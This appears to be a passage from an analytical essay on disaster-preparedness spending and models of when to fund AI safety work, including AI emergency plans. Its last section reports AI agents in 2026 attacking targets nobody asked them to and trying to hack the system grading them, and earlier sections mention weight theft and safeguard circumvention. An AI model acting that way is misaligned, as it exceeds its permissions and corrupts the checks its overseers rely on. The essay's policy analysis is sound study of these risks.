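Petkov also cites two studies of single projects with very low returns. The first, by Dundas, concerns a 22-foot dune system at Harvey Cedars, a seaside town in New Jersey, which cost $261 million. Hurricane Sandy tested it in 2012, and according to Petkov it saved the government $46 million, or 18 cents per dollar. (Later in the same paper he gives the saving as $58 million, or 22 cents.)

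One storm is not enough to estimate what the dunes will save over their lifetime. These dunes faced Sandy, which Petkov describes as a 700-year event. A storm that rare has about a 7 percent chance of happening in any 50 years, so most dunes never face one. But these dunes will also hold back many smaller storms, and the $46 million leaves out private losses.

House prices can reflect the protection buyers expect from the dunes in future storms. Buyers paid a total of $170 million more for houses behind the dunes, or 65 cents per dollar of the dunes' cost. Adding the government's savings after Sandy brings the total to at most $216 million, or 83 cents per dollar, since the two may overlap. The dunes could still be worth their cost if they save the government enough in later storms, or if buyers underestimate the danger.

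In the second case, Landry and colleagues asked what New Orleans residents would pay for a levee able to withstand a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest category. The levee would cost an estimated $10 billion, and Petkov reports that residents valued it at $118 million, about a cent per dollar. (Elsewhere he writes $181 million, so he has probably swapped two digits in one of the figures.)

This result measures willingness to pay, which can differ enormously from avoided damage. Residents may expect the federal government to pay for much of the rebuilding or doubt that the levee would work, and many have little money to offer. Suppose the levee would prevent a loss of $100 billion, an invented figure. Over 75 years at a discount rate of 2.2 percent, it would break even if such a hurricane came about once in 370 years. An engineer could therefore approve a levee that the people behind it would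 not pay for. The valuation is still useful evidence for a city council that has to raise local taxes to build one.

### Seven dollars or fifteen

Healy and Malhotra found that each dollar spent saves 7 dollars in one election cycle and 15 dollars when all later cycles are included. Petkov cites the first figure, and the paper's abstract gives the second. For every estimate in this literature, readers need to know how many years of savings it includes.

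| Study | Money counted | Period of savings | Saved per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healy and Malhotra | Federal preparation | One election cycle | $7.37 |
| Healy and Malhotra | Federal preparation | All later cycles | About $15 |
| Davlasheridze and colleagues, according to Petkov | FEMA spending | One year | $1.15 |
| Petkov | Federal grants and county spending | Five years | $1.13 |
| Petkov | Federal grants and county spending | 20 years | Close to $3 |

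The $1.15 and $1.13 rows cover different periods, so their similarity does not mean they agree. If the $1.15 recurs every year, it adds up to about $11 under the interest rate and depreciation that Healy and Malhotra assumed, which is fairly close to $15.

Petkov's result is then the odd one out. Over 20 years, Healy and Malhotra's method gives about 13 dollars, more than four times his figure. Several differences could explain the gap:

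- Healy and Malhotra studied a period when federal spending on preparation was tiny, so officials may have funded only the best projects.
- Petkov's local spending includes irrigation, land conservation and some regulation of mining, which prevent few storm losses.
- He left out the 1 percent of counties with the most damage, which may be where protection saves the most.
- The damage database that Healy and Malhotra used sometimes splits a region's losses evenly between its counties, and Petkov argues that this can overstate the losses of individual counties.

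Despite these disagreements, all three studies find that spending before disasters reduces later damage, and none counts the avoided deaths and injuries that make up so much of the engineering estimates. They give good reason to think that American governments spent too little beforehand, but their results are too imprecise to show how much more those governments should have spent.

### What voters reward

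From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparation, according to Healy and Malhotra. Preparation received 6 percent of the total. Adding federal disaster loans to relief lowers that share to about 4 percent. Including local mitigation spending would raise it, since counties in Petkov's sample spend about as much from their own budgets as they receive in federal mitigation grants.

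Relief spending also grew much faster than spending on preparation. In the three years before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparation for every dollar of relief. In the three years before the 2004 election, it spent one cent. Including the grants to fire departments that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001 raises the later figure to 5 cents, but most of that grant money was for dealing with terrorism.

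Healy and Malhotra think voters are part of the reason governments spend too little on preparing for disasters. They compared each county's vote for the president's party in the elections from 1988 to 2004 with the disaster spending it had received. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share rose by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000 of relief. They found no evidence that spending on preparation won votes. Its estimated effect was slightly negative, and even the top of the confidence interval was less than a sixth of the estimated effect of relief.

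A president who wants to be re-elected therefore has a reason to pay for relief but not for preparation such as levees. Healy and Malhotra calculated that spending an extra dollar per person on preparation in 2000 would have cost $291 million and left the country $4.07 billion better off. That estimate uses the average return. With the lower marginal return of $9 per dollar spent, the gain is about $2.4 billion.

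The title calls voters myopic, but the evidence for that is mixed. If voters cared only about the recent past, spending in the year before an election should have mattered most, and it did not. Voters also did not reward preparation projects that began and ended within one presidential term. The clearest pattern is that relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers with ruined crops, and not when it paid for shared purposes, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 percent of preparation spending went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters dislike paying for prevention or are indifferent to all public works.

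That distinction affects how the incentive could be changed. If voters respond to money they receive themselves, a grant for a family's storm shutters might win votes where a levee does not, but neither will win votes if voters do not care about events that have not happened.

### When people do support preparation

Fear created by a recent disaster can change voters' priorities for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64 percent of California voters approved a bond measure with $4.1 billion for flood control. Experts had been warning about the state's levees since before the hurricane. In Los Angeles County, which would get little direct benefit, 67 percent voted for the measure. In New Orleans, concern soon faded. Late in 2006, 30 percent of residents named levees and other flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By the middle of 2008, only 2 percent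 named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked different questions, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

Voters may also reward preparation they can see. In the late 1990s FEMA ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million each and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this evidence only suggestive because FEMA chose the communities and they could not rule out other differences between those communities and the rest of the country.

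Petkov's data are newer and show local governments paying for protection without a federal grant. After a damaging storm, however, counties where residents disagreed more about the priority of climate policy spent less on protection than similar counties where they agreed, and the difference was larger for local money than for federal grants. This is a correlation, and Petkov measured opinion only once for each county, but it suggests that an argument over why storms are getting worse can delay a drainage project that both sides would find useful.

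### The cancelled BRIC grants

A recent American case shows how insecure money for preparation can be. FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) programme pays states, towns and tribes to protect themselves before disasters. It became law during Donald Trump's first term, but FEMA cancelled it in April 2025, early in his second, and called it "wasteful and ineffective". CBS News' *FEMA resumes disaster mitigation program following judge's order* (2026) and a statement from the Oregon Department of Emergency Management, *Following Pushback from Oregon Officials, Federal BRIC Mitigation Funding Resuming* (2026), describe the events.

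| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | FEMA cancels BRIC and halts about $3.6 billion for nearly 700 projects |
| December 2025 | After 22 states and the District of Columbia sue, a federal judge rules that FEMA cannot end the programme |
| March 2026 | Judge Richard Stearns again orders FEMA to restore the money |
| March 18, 2026 | FEMA tells states that it will resume work on grants from fiscal years 2020 to 2023 once its own funding lapse ends |
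| March 25, 2026 | FEMA invites applications for $1 billion, covering fiscal years 2024 and 2025 |

The cancellation stopped work in many places. WHQR's *After multiple court orders, FEMA says it plans to reinstate climate resiliency* (2026) reported that North Carolina had lost $200 million in grants already awarded. Hickory was waiting for millions of dollars to protect a wastewater plant from floods, and Hillsborough's effort to move a water pump station off a floodplain had stalled. As of March 20, 2026, the state's justice department said no money had arrived.

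Delay increases expected losses even if FEMA eventually pays for every project. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimates that past federal grants prevent losses each year worth about 15 percent of what the grants cost. If the halted BRIC projects prevented losses at the same rate, each year of delay would add about $540 million in expected losses. News reports cannot show this loss because nobody knows which floods the unbuilt walls would have stopped.

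Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that cancelling preparation would lose a president few votes. Two thirds of the counties that lost BRIC money had voted for Trump in 2024, according to CBS News, so the cuts also affected his supporters. But both Republican and Democratic lawmakers objected to them. Cancelling a flood wall that a town has already planned may anger people more than building one pleases them, although nobody has yet tested this with election results.

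Under the restored programme, FEMA no longer pays for hazard mitigation planning or gives direct technical help, which small towns without their own engineers are most likely to need. But it limits how much one recipient can get and gives priority to new applicants and poor communities, after complaints that the old programme favoured coastal states. FEMA's announcement says BRIC should move federal money away from "reactive post-disaster spending".

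BRIC is only one source of mitigation money. Presidents usually add mitigation grants to the aid they approve after a major disaster, but by late March 2026 Trump had not approved a request for these grants in a year. Lawrence (2026) reported in November, in *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience*, that FEMA was offering $400 million to reduce flooding and had awarded nearly $900 million in other grants. The $900 million includes both recovery and mitigation grants, so it is unclear how much of it will help protect people from future disasters.

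## Models of when to spend on AI safety

Researchers have no past cases to measure, so they have built models, in the tradition of the cost-loss model, of how to divide effort on AI safety between now and crunch time. Most of these models concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that is roughly as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, and *existential risk*, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential.

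### Reasons to start early and reasons to wait

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the philosopher Toby Ord, lists the main considerations in words. Ord describes someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the biggest danger, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord calls this *nearsightedness*. He thinks specific research done now could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

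Some other kinds of work are worth more when done early. Changing course helps more the sooner it happens. A skill or a better-run organisation is useful for longer, and an hour spent recruiting can produce a hundred hours of other people's work later. Ord's last reason is *serial depth*: some research has to happen in stages, each finished before the next can start. He is least sure of this one, because business examples suggest a lead of a couple of years at most.

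He concluded that people should first build general resources, such as trained staff, money and political influence, and leave most of the specialist research for later. A little early research is still useful, to find out whether the danger is real and to win academic respect. When he wrote, surveyed experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by about 2040 or 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. Twelve of those years have passed, so by his reasoning more of the effort should now go to specialist research.

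### Why unlikely early dates can deserve more work

Ord's argument assumes that there will be time to act later. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered what follows if nobody knows when AI will arrive. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares safety work that would help if AI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it arrived in 20 to 70 years.

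Cotton-Barratt assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the work done. If each tenfold increase in work adds 10 percentage points, going from 100 researcher-years to 101 adds 0.043 points, and going from 1,000 to 1,001 adds about a tenth of that. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each extra researcher-year raises the chance of success by more. The value of "soon" work relative to "later" work is the product of three ratios, which he asked his colleagues to estimate.

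| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI comes soon, relative to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| How well today's work fits the soon problem, relative to the later one | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work the later problem will get, relative to the soon one | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

Multiplying the medians gives 3.3, so an extra year of work on the less likely early case is worth about three times as much as one on the late case. In a second model, work done today attracts more work, and the total grows exponentially. Raising the total by 1 percent now still raises it by 1 percent whenever AI arrives, so the shortage of time no longer favours the early case. By that calculation, work on the late case is about one and a half times as valuable.

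Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two, and thinks the models give solid reason to believe that neither kind of work is worth vastly more than the other. Even that claims more than the data support, since multiplying the lowest estimates in the table gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153. He also argues that too few people may volunteer to prepare for an unlikely early date, because they will probably look foolish afterwards. That argument doesn't depend on the estimates.

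### One funder, three stocks

The most detailed model adds investment returns on unspent money. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money that the effective altruism movement, a network of donors and researchers, has set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder chooses how much to spend, and the choices change three stocks.

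- *Money* shrinks with spending and grows with investment returns and new donors, by 20 percent a year at first and 8.5 percent eventually.
- *Research* grows with each year's research spending raised to the power 0.3, and 3 percent of it goes out of date each year.
- *Influence* over AI developers grows with spending raised to the power 0.2. It halves in under three years without upkeep, and becomes up to 50 times as expensive as it was in 2015 because others compete for it.

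Research and influence combine into a score for preparedness. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve: extra preparedness adds little when there is hardly any, a lot in the middle, and little again near the top. The funder chooses the schedule that maximises

*U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × e^(−*dt*) d*t*,

where *Q*(*t*) is the chance of success if AGI arrives at time *t*, *p*(*t*) is the probability that it arrives then, and *d* is a discount rate of 2 percent. The discount allows for other disasters that would make the work pointless. At 2 percent, success in 2100 counts for 21 percent as much as success in 2022.

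The model raises each year's spending, in millions of dollars, to the power of 0.3, so spending everything at the last minute produces less research. Spending $1 billion in one year produces 1,000^0.3 = 7.9 units of research. Spending $100 million a year for ten years produces 10 × 100^0.3 = 40 units, five times as much, before interest and depreciation.

### Five percent a year, or thirty-five

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three levels of difficulty and three median dates for AGI. They set the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 at 25 percent in the easy case, 10 percent in the medium case and 4 percent in the hard case. The table gives the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030, followed in brackets by the gain in *U* over spending a constant 4 percent.

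| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5 to 6.5% (+2%) |

They estimated that funders were spending at most 3 percent, and tentatively concluded that the rate should be at least 5 percent and in some cases up to 35 percent. In most cases the best schedule beat the simpler policy of spending only the returns by 5 to 15 percent. These gains are relative increases in a probability, *U*. In one run *U* is 0.317, and a 15 percent gain that brought it to that level would add about 4 percentage points.

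The hard row changes most with the date because of the S-curve. A funder on the flat lower part of the curve does better to save until the money can reach the steep part if there are decades to go, but gains little by waiting if there are only eight years.

Cook and Corlouer later added a test that treats nearly all the inputs as uncertain at once. In that test, the best fixed spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8 percent a year until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. They warn that the test used few samples. Its results still seem a better guide than the 35 percent rate, which is right only if AGI is near, safety is hard and the funder knows both.

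The model's estimate of the movement's wealth, $32.3 billion, included $17 billion for the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose companies went bankrupt within weeks of the paper's first publication. Excluding his fortune, the movement's wealth had grown by about 6 or 7 percent a year since 2015, rather than 21 percent. In the paper's own tests, slower growth lowers the best spending rate, but that rate is still higher than the rate at which funders were spending. Halving the starting money cuts *U* from 0.317 to 0.219.

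The model also leaves out most other actors. It omits independent safety research, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, and assumes that spending does not affect when AGI arrives. If several funders and AI companies respond to one another, the problem becomes a strategic game, and there may be no single best spending schedule.

### Spending after the alarm

Cook and Corlouer also modelled a "fire alarm", after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend some of the remaining money at once. This is the closest any of these models comes to representing lead time. An alarm six months ahead, with 10 percent of the money available to spend, raised *U* by 36 percent. An alarm a year ahead, with 20 percent available, raised it by 56 percent. The second case adds both time and money, so the difference does not measure the value of six more months alone.

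These gains are doubtful because the modeled effect of rushing research depends on the unit of money. Cook and Corlouer expected rushed research to be less productive, so they lowered the power on spending from 0.3 to 0.05. For spending of $400 million a year, measured in millions, 400^0.3 is 6.0 and 400^0.05 is 1.3, so rushed research is much less productive, as they intended. Measured in billions, 0.4^0.3 is 0.76 and 0.4^0.05 is 0.96, so rushed research is more productive. The problem doesn't affect the main table, which has no alarm, or the later test, which uses the same power before and after the alarm.

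It is also unclear whether a funder who expects an alarm should spend more or less beforehand. Including the alarm raised early spending in the first set of results, but in the notes to the later test, Cook and Corlouer write that leaving it out would probably raise early spending. The alarm could have either effect. If money can do a lot of good at the last minute, a funder has reason to save some. But Cook and Corlouer also assume that doubling the research done before the alarm makes work during it 1.23 times as productive. Early research then makes late action worth more, as readiness did in the hurricane town.

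### A peak after the most likely year

In a second version of the model, the funder has a stock of "things that grow", such as skills, people and trust, and can use it up to produce direct work that soon loses its value. Cook and Corlouer call this "crunching". If the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the best plan is to crunch at most about 3 percent a year at first. If it is 2030, the best starting rate is 5 to 10 percent. In every case, the heaviest crunching starts after the most likely year for AGI.

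Some readers found this strange, and one asked whether it refuted the model. The reason is that the stock keeps growing. Suppose it grows by 20 percent a year, and the chance of AGI is 5 percent lower next year than this year. A unit saved this year becomes 1.2 units next year, each weighted by 0.95 because AGI is less likely then. After the 2 percent discount, that is worth 1.12 units today, so waiting is better.

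The most likely year for AGI is a misleading guide to when to spend. Cook and Corlouer use a log-normal curve, which rises quickly and has a long tail of late dates. With a median of 2040 and a 75 percent chance of AGI by 2060, the curve peaks in about 2027, and only 13 percent of the probability falls before then. A funder who spent most heavily in 2027 would be too early in most of the futures the curve describes. The assumption that a community's skills and trust can grow by at least 20 percent a year for decades deserves more doubt.

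### What it is worth to know the date

Better forecasts should be valuable if the best schedule depends so much on the date. Cook (2022), *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the same model to compare a funder who expects AGI around 2027 with one who expects it around 2039. A funder who is almost certain of the later date, then becomes convinced of the earlier one and changes spending to match, gains 40 percent in *U* according to the summary, or 35 percent in the worked example. Changing from the earlier date to the later one gains about 20 percent.

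The analysis of the charts in the same post suggests the opposite, with larger gains for people who were wrongly confident of early dates. So the model shows that a confident mistake is harmful, but not which mistake is worse. Cook's more useful finding is that moving one's probability for the early date by less than 10 percentage points has little or no value, because the spending schedule hardly changes. Funders were spending less than was best even for 2039, so a push to spend more was right under either date.

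### Keeping something for afterwards

Michael Dickens, who writes about when donors should give, reached much lower spending rates with a simpler model. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a group of donors decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research is enough. If they have funded too little research by the time it arrives, everyone dies.

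| Median date of AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1 to 2% |
| 2050 | Rising to a peak of 3% a year |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

For a transformative AI date about a decade away, Dickens gets 5 percent where Cook and Corlouer get 25 to 35. A large part of the gap comes from what counts as valuable in each model. In Dickens's model, money left over after a successful transition still does good, so spending it all on safety has a cost. In an earlier draft without that feature, donors spent a much larger share each decade, and sometimes everything. His donors can also turn any sum into research instantly, so they lose nothing by waiting and then spending a lot at once, while Cook and Corlouer's donors lose heavily if they do that.

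Nobody has the facts needed to tell which model is more realistic. Dickens himself points out that altruists' savings could become useless after AGI. He, Cook and Corlouer agree that earlier AGI dates justify faster spending. Dickens also adapted his model from money to people, assuming that recruitment and training return 20 percent a year and that the median date is 2050. The best plan was then to do nothing but build capacity until about 2050, which is an extreme form of Ord's advice, but Dickens was not sure he had modelled this correctly.

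### What a whole country should spend

These models divide up a fixed pot of donors' money. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers how big the pot should be, starting with a comparison to Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output, mostly by staying at home, in response to a virus that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. Many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

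The pandemic is a benchmark and does not supply the model's inputs. Jones grants that nobody thinks the 4 percent was the ideal amount. His main input is the value that US agencies put on a life, about 10 million dollars. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, more than a year's output per head. Jones then assumes that

- without any spending, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time;
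- money can remove at most half of that risk;
- spending a whole year's output would remove half of what is removable.

He finds that the country should spend 15.8 percent of its output on AI safety every year for the decade. In 10 million runs with varied inputs, the best share averaged 8.1 percent and was zero in a third of the runs. These figures leave out future generations, and counting as many future people as are alive today raises the 15.8 percent to 29.5 percent.

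The main result in the March 2025 draft does not fit its inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years costs about 1.6 years of output. That spending removes two thirds of the removable risk, and Jones values removing all of it at 0.6 of a year's output. The formula appears to count the value of life in years and income in ten-year periods, which makes the benefits ten times too large. With both in the same units, the first dollar spent would bring about 42 cents in benefits, and the best amount to spend at a 1 percent risk would be zero.

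With Jones's other inputs, spending is worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4 percent. Because the benefit is proportional to the risk, optimal spending is 8.3 percent of output for a risk of 5 percent and 15.8 percent for a risk of 10 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answers were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The claim that a selfish country should spend several percent of its output therefore holds at the risks the researchers estimated, but not at the cautious 1 percent that made the claim striking.

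In Jones's model, a country spends at a constant rate until the danger arrives. The model offers little guidance on when to spend, and it includes no warning and no reserve.

### A pause before deployment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cut death rates at all ages to those of healthy 20-year-olds, these people could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it now would then lengthen their lives on average as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

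That compares launching now with never launching, but the more useful question is whether to wait another year while safety improves. If people have 40 years of life left on average, about 2.5 percent die each year, so waiting is worthwhile, roughly, if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percent of its current value. If a year's work cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 10 percent, the chance of success rises by an eighth, from 80 to 90 percent, so waiting is clearly right. If it cuts the risk from 5 to 4.5 percent, more people die during the wait than the added safety saves.

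For many inputs to his model, Bostrom finds it best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Ord's point about nearsightedness gives one reason a late pause might be worth more than an early one, since researchers could study the actual system. Bostrom's result depends heavily on leaving out future generations. He notes that if they count, even very long delays can be justified when they lower existential risk.

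### Measured and guessed inputs

| Input | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| Past spending on AI safety | Grant records of one large foundation ($243.5 million since 2015), scaled up by a guess at its share of the total |
| Money available in 2022 | Published estimates of donors' wealth, times a guess at the share meant for AI |
| Long-run investment return | Historical stock market returns |
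| Value of a life | The figure that US agencies use |
| Date of AGI | Surveys and public forecasts |
| Chance of catastrophe | Surveys of researchers, or an assumption |
| How much spending reduces the danger | Guesses |
| How fast research goes out of date | A guess |
| How much less a rushed dollar achieves | A guess |

These models rely on guesses for the effects of spending, and their measured inputs are mostly financial. Cook supplied the numbers for his model with Corlouer, which has about 40 adjustable inputs, and admits, "I've spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more."

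How to divide effort between now and later depends most on a guessed exponent that sets how quickly returns diminish. Cook and Corlouer use 0.3 for research and think the value could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. Spreading a sum over ten years instead of spending it in one produces 7.9 times as much research if the exponent is 0.1, but only 2.5 times as much if it is 0.6. They suggest that citation counts or records of researchers' output could narrow the range.

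## Applying the disaster findings to preparation before transformative AI

Several groups borrow from disaster management when they plan for AI emergencies. Their proposals rely on judgement and analogy, since nobody has measured what a hotline or a drill would save in an AI emergency. The disaster findings are most useful for the narrower question of how the best mix of measures changes with the amount of warning.

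### Plans for AI emergencies

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, describe three emergencies that the US government might face.

- An AI system speeds up research on its own successors until its developer loses control.
- A foreign power steals a powerful model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run the model.
- A company publishes a model's weights, and within months people find a cheap way around its safeguards and use it to develop biological weapons.

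For each scenario, Wasil and colleagues ask whether officials would notice the danger, whether the news would reach someone with the power to act, and what that person could do. Their ten recommendations include regular interviews with staff at AI companies, auditors who work inside the companies, a hotline whose staff understand AI, written plans with triggers for action, and drills. In Kerr County, forecasters telephoned the sheriff's office and nobody answered. Wasil and colleagues worry about a similar failure, in which an official receives an alarming report and does not know whom to tell, or tells a superior who does not understand why faster AI research is dangerous.

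The time to respond differs greatly between these emergencies. If a developer is losing control, Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt work on the system, secure its weights and bring experts together within 48 hours. For weight theft and publication, Wasil and colleagues recommend mostly prevention, because nobody can take back the weights afterward. The earthquake findings also favored prevention, since earthquakes give only a few seconds of warning.

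Detection takes time too. Wasil and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers at the leading companies perhaps once a month. A danger sign that appears at a random time between interviews would then go unreported for about two weeks on average. In their scenario, the AI system overtakes the best human scientists within a few days to a few months, so monthly interviews could easily miss the fastest version, while an auditor who works in the building might catch it.

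China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026). They sort possible measures into the four phases of Chinese emergency law.

| Phase | Examples for AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safety measures tied to dangerous capabilities; direct channels between developers and government |
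| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities; checks for AI systems that copy themselves to other computers |
| Response and rescue | Suspending access to a dangerous model; reporting the incident |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that blame nobody; exercises based on past incidents |

Zhang and colleagues focus mainly on prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Their main proposal is that regulators require *frontier safety policies*, in which a developer states in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Saxony's automatic flood emergencies work in a similar way. But a company can rewrite its own policy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, and in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to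 pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

Some laws now set deadlines for reporting incidents. California gives large developers 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will give them 72 hours from January 2027. A government that first hears of an emergency after 72 hours has missed the period in which Wasil and colleagues want it to halt development and secure the weights.

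RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports a common finding from its research on advanced AI, that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. RAND researchers also look for "no regret" investments, which would be worth making even if the danger never came. In disaster preparation, one example is a school gymnasium that doubles as a tornado shelter.

Maharaj's *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety* recommends AI-free zones, drills, quarantine procedures and human backups for work that AI does. Maharaj thinks people probably won't use an off switch without backups, because so much money depends on keeping the system running. In an invented example, switching off an AI system costs $100 billion and would avoid a possible loss of $1 trillion. Under the cost-loss rule, switching it off is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above 10 percent. If backups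 cut the cost to $20 billion, the threshold falls to 2 percent, so people could act on a much weaker warning.

The London think tank Chatham House compared the responses to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry computer attack of 2017 and Covid-19. It concluded that crises speed up the use of existing institutions but rarely create new ones. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but WannaCry clearly shows the value of mitigation. The attack used a known software flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in a day. Some British hospital trusts shut down their systems because central advice had not come early enough, but fixing the flaw beforehand would have protected them without any advice.

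### Mitigation, readiness and the warning window

A simple formula shows how such measures could interact. It is an assumption for illustration, with no data behind it:

remaining loss = 100 × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *r* × *u*).

Without protection the loss is 100. The other letters are shares between 0 and 1.

- *m* is the share of the loss that mitigation removes. For AI, mitigation could include keeping weights on isolated computers and fixing software flaws before an AI system can exploit them.
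- *r* is readiness, the share of the remaining loss that people could prevent if they had all the time they needed. It depends on trained staff, working backups, and officials who have practised halting a training run.
- *u* is the share of useful actions that fit in the warning window. Cutting off access to a model may take minutes, moving weights to a secure site may take weeks, and solving a hard research problem may take years.

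Suppose ten actions would each help equally. Two take hours, two take days, three take several weeks and three take years. A week's warning leaves time for four of them, so *u* is 0.4. Three months' warning leaves time for seven, so *u* is 0.7.

The table compares an improvement in readiness with an improvement in mitigation.

| Improvement | Loss avoided, *u* = 0.3 | Loss avoided, *u* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
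| Raise *r* from 0.2 to 0.8, with *m* at 0 | 18 | 54 |
| Raise *m* from 0 to 0.3, with *r* at 0.2 | 28.2 | 24.6 |

Mitigation saves more than readiness when few actions fit into the window, but readiness saves more than twice as much as mitigation when most of them fit. The two save the same amount when *u* is about 0.45, so in the example a week's warning slightly favours mitigation and three months' warning clearly favours readiness.

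This comparison assumes both improvements cost the same. Drills and phone lists may be far cheaper than secure data centres. If the improvement in readiness cost a third as much, it would avoid more loss per dollar even in the short window.

The two improvements also overlap, as the raised house and the flood warning did. With *u* at 0.9, making both saves 62.4, although their separate savings add up to 78.6.

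Extra time reduces losses more for people who are prepared. Raising *u* from 0.3 to 0.9 cuts the loss by 12 when *r* is 0.2 and by 48 when *r* is 0.8. A deliberate slowdown in AI development would provide extra time, and by this formula it would reduce losses four times as much for a well-prepared government (*r* = 0.8) as for a poorly prepared one (*r* = 0.2).

The advice for short windows depends on the form of the formula. Here readiness determines how much people can do, but it has no effect on how fast they do it, and drills make people faster. Suppose instead that an unprepared team completes a share *u* of the useful actions in the window and a perfectly prepared team completes all of them:

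remaining loss = 100 × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *u*^(1 − *r*)).

The same improvement in readiness now saves 40.4 when *u* is 0.3 and 6.0 when *u* is 0.9, while the improvement in mitigation saves 18.5 and 2.4. Readiness saves more than mitigation in both cases, and it is worth most when time is short.

Each version fits some of the flood evidence. Kreibich and colleagues found no measurable benefit from a warning unless the household knew what to do, which matches the original formula because time alone achieved little. At Camp Mystic, staff drove girls out a few cabins at a time, although a rehearsed walk uphill would have been much quicker, which fits the second version. The right version for an AI emergency probably differs by task. Practice could make shutting off access much faster, but it won't shorten a research problem from years to days.

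### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that a swarm of them attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at his own company. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

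An attack that nobody ordered can hit its target without any lead time. In the formula, *u* is then zero, so only mitigation, such as a better-sealed test environment, can reduce the harm.

The attack was also a warning of worse ones. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's guess, but planners can use it as a rough lead time.

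Developers then slowed down in stages. On August 19, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), by the technology writer Siegler, described the most advanced work as "sort of paused", although no formal agreement existed. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it later called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). On November 30, Anthropic said it had put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data.

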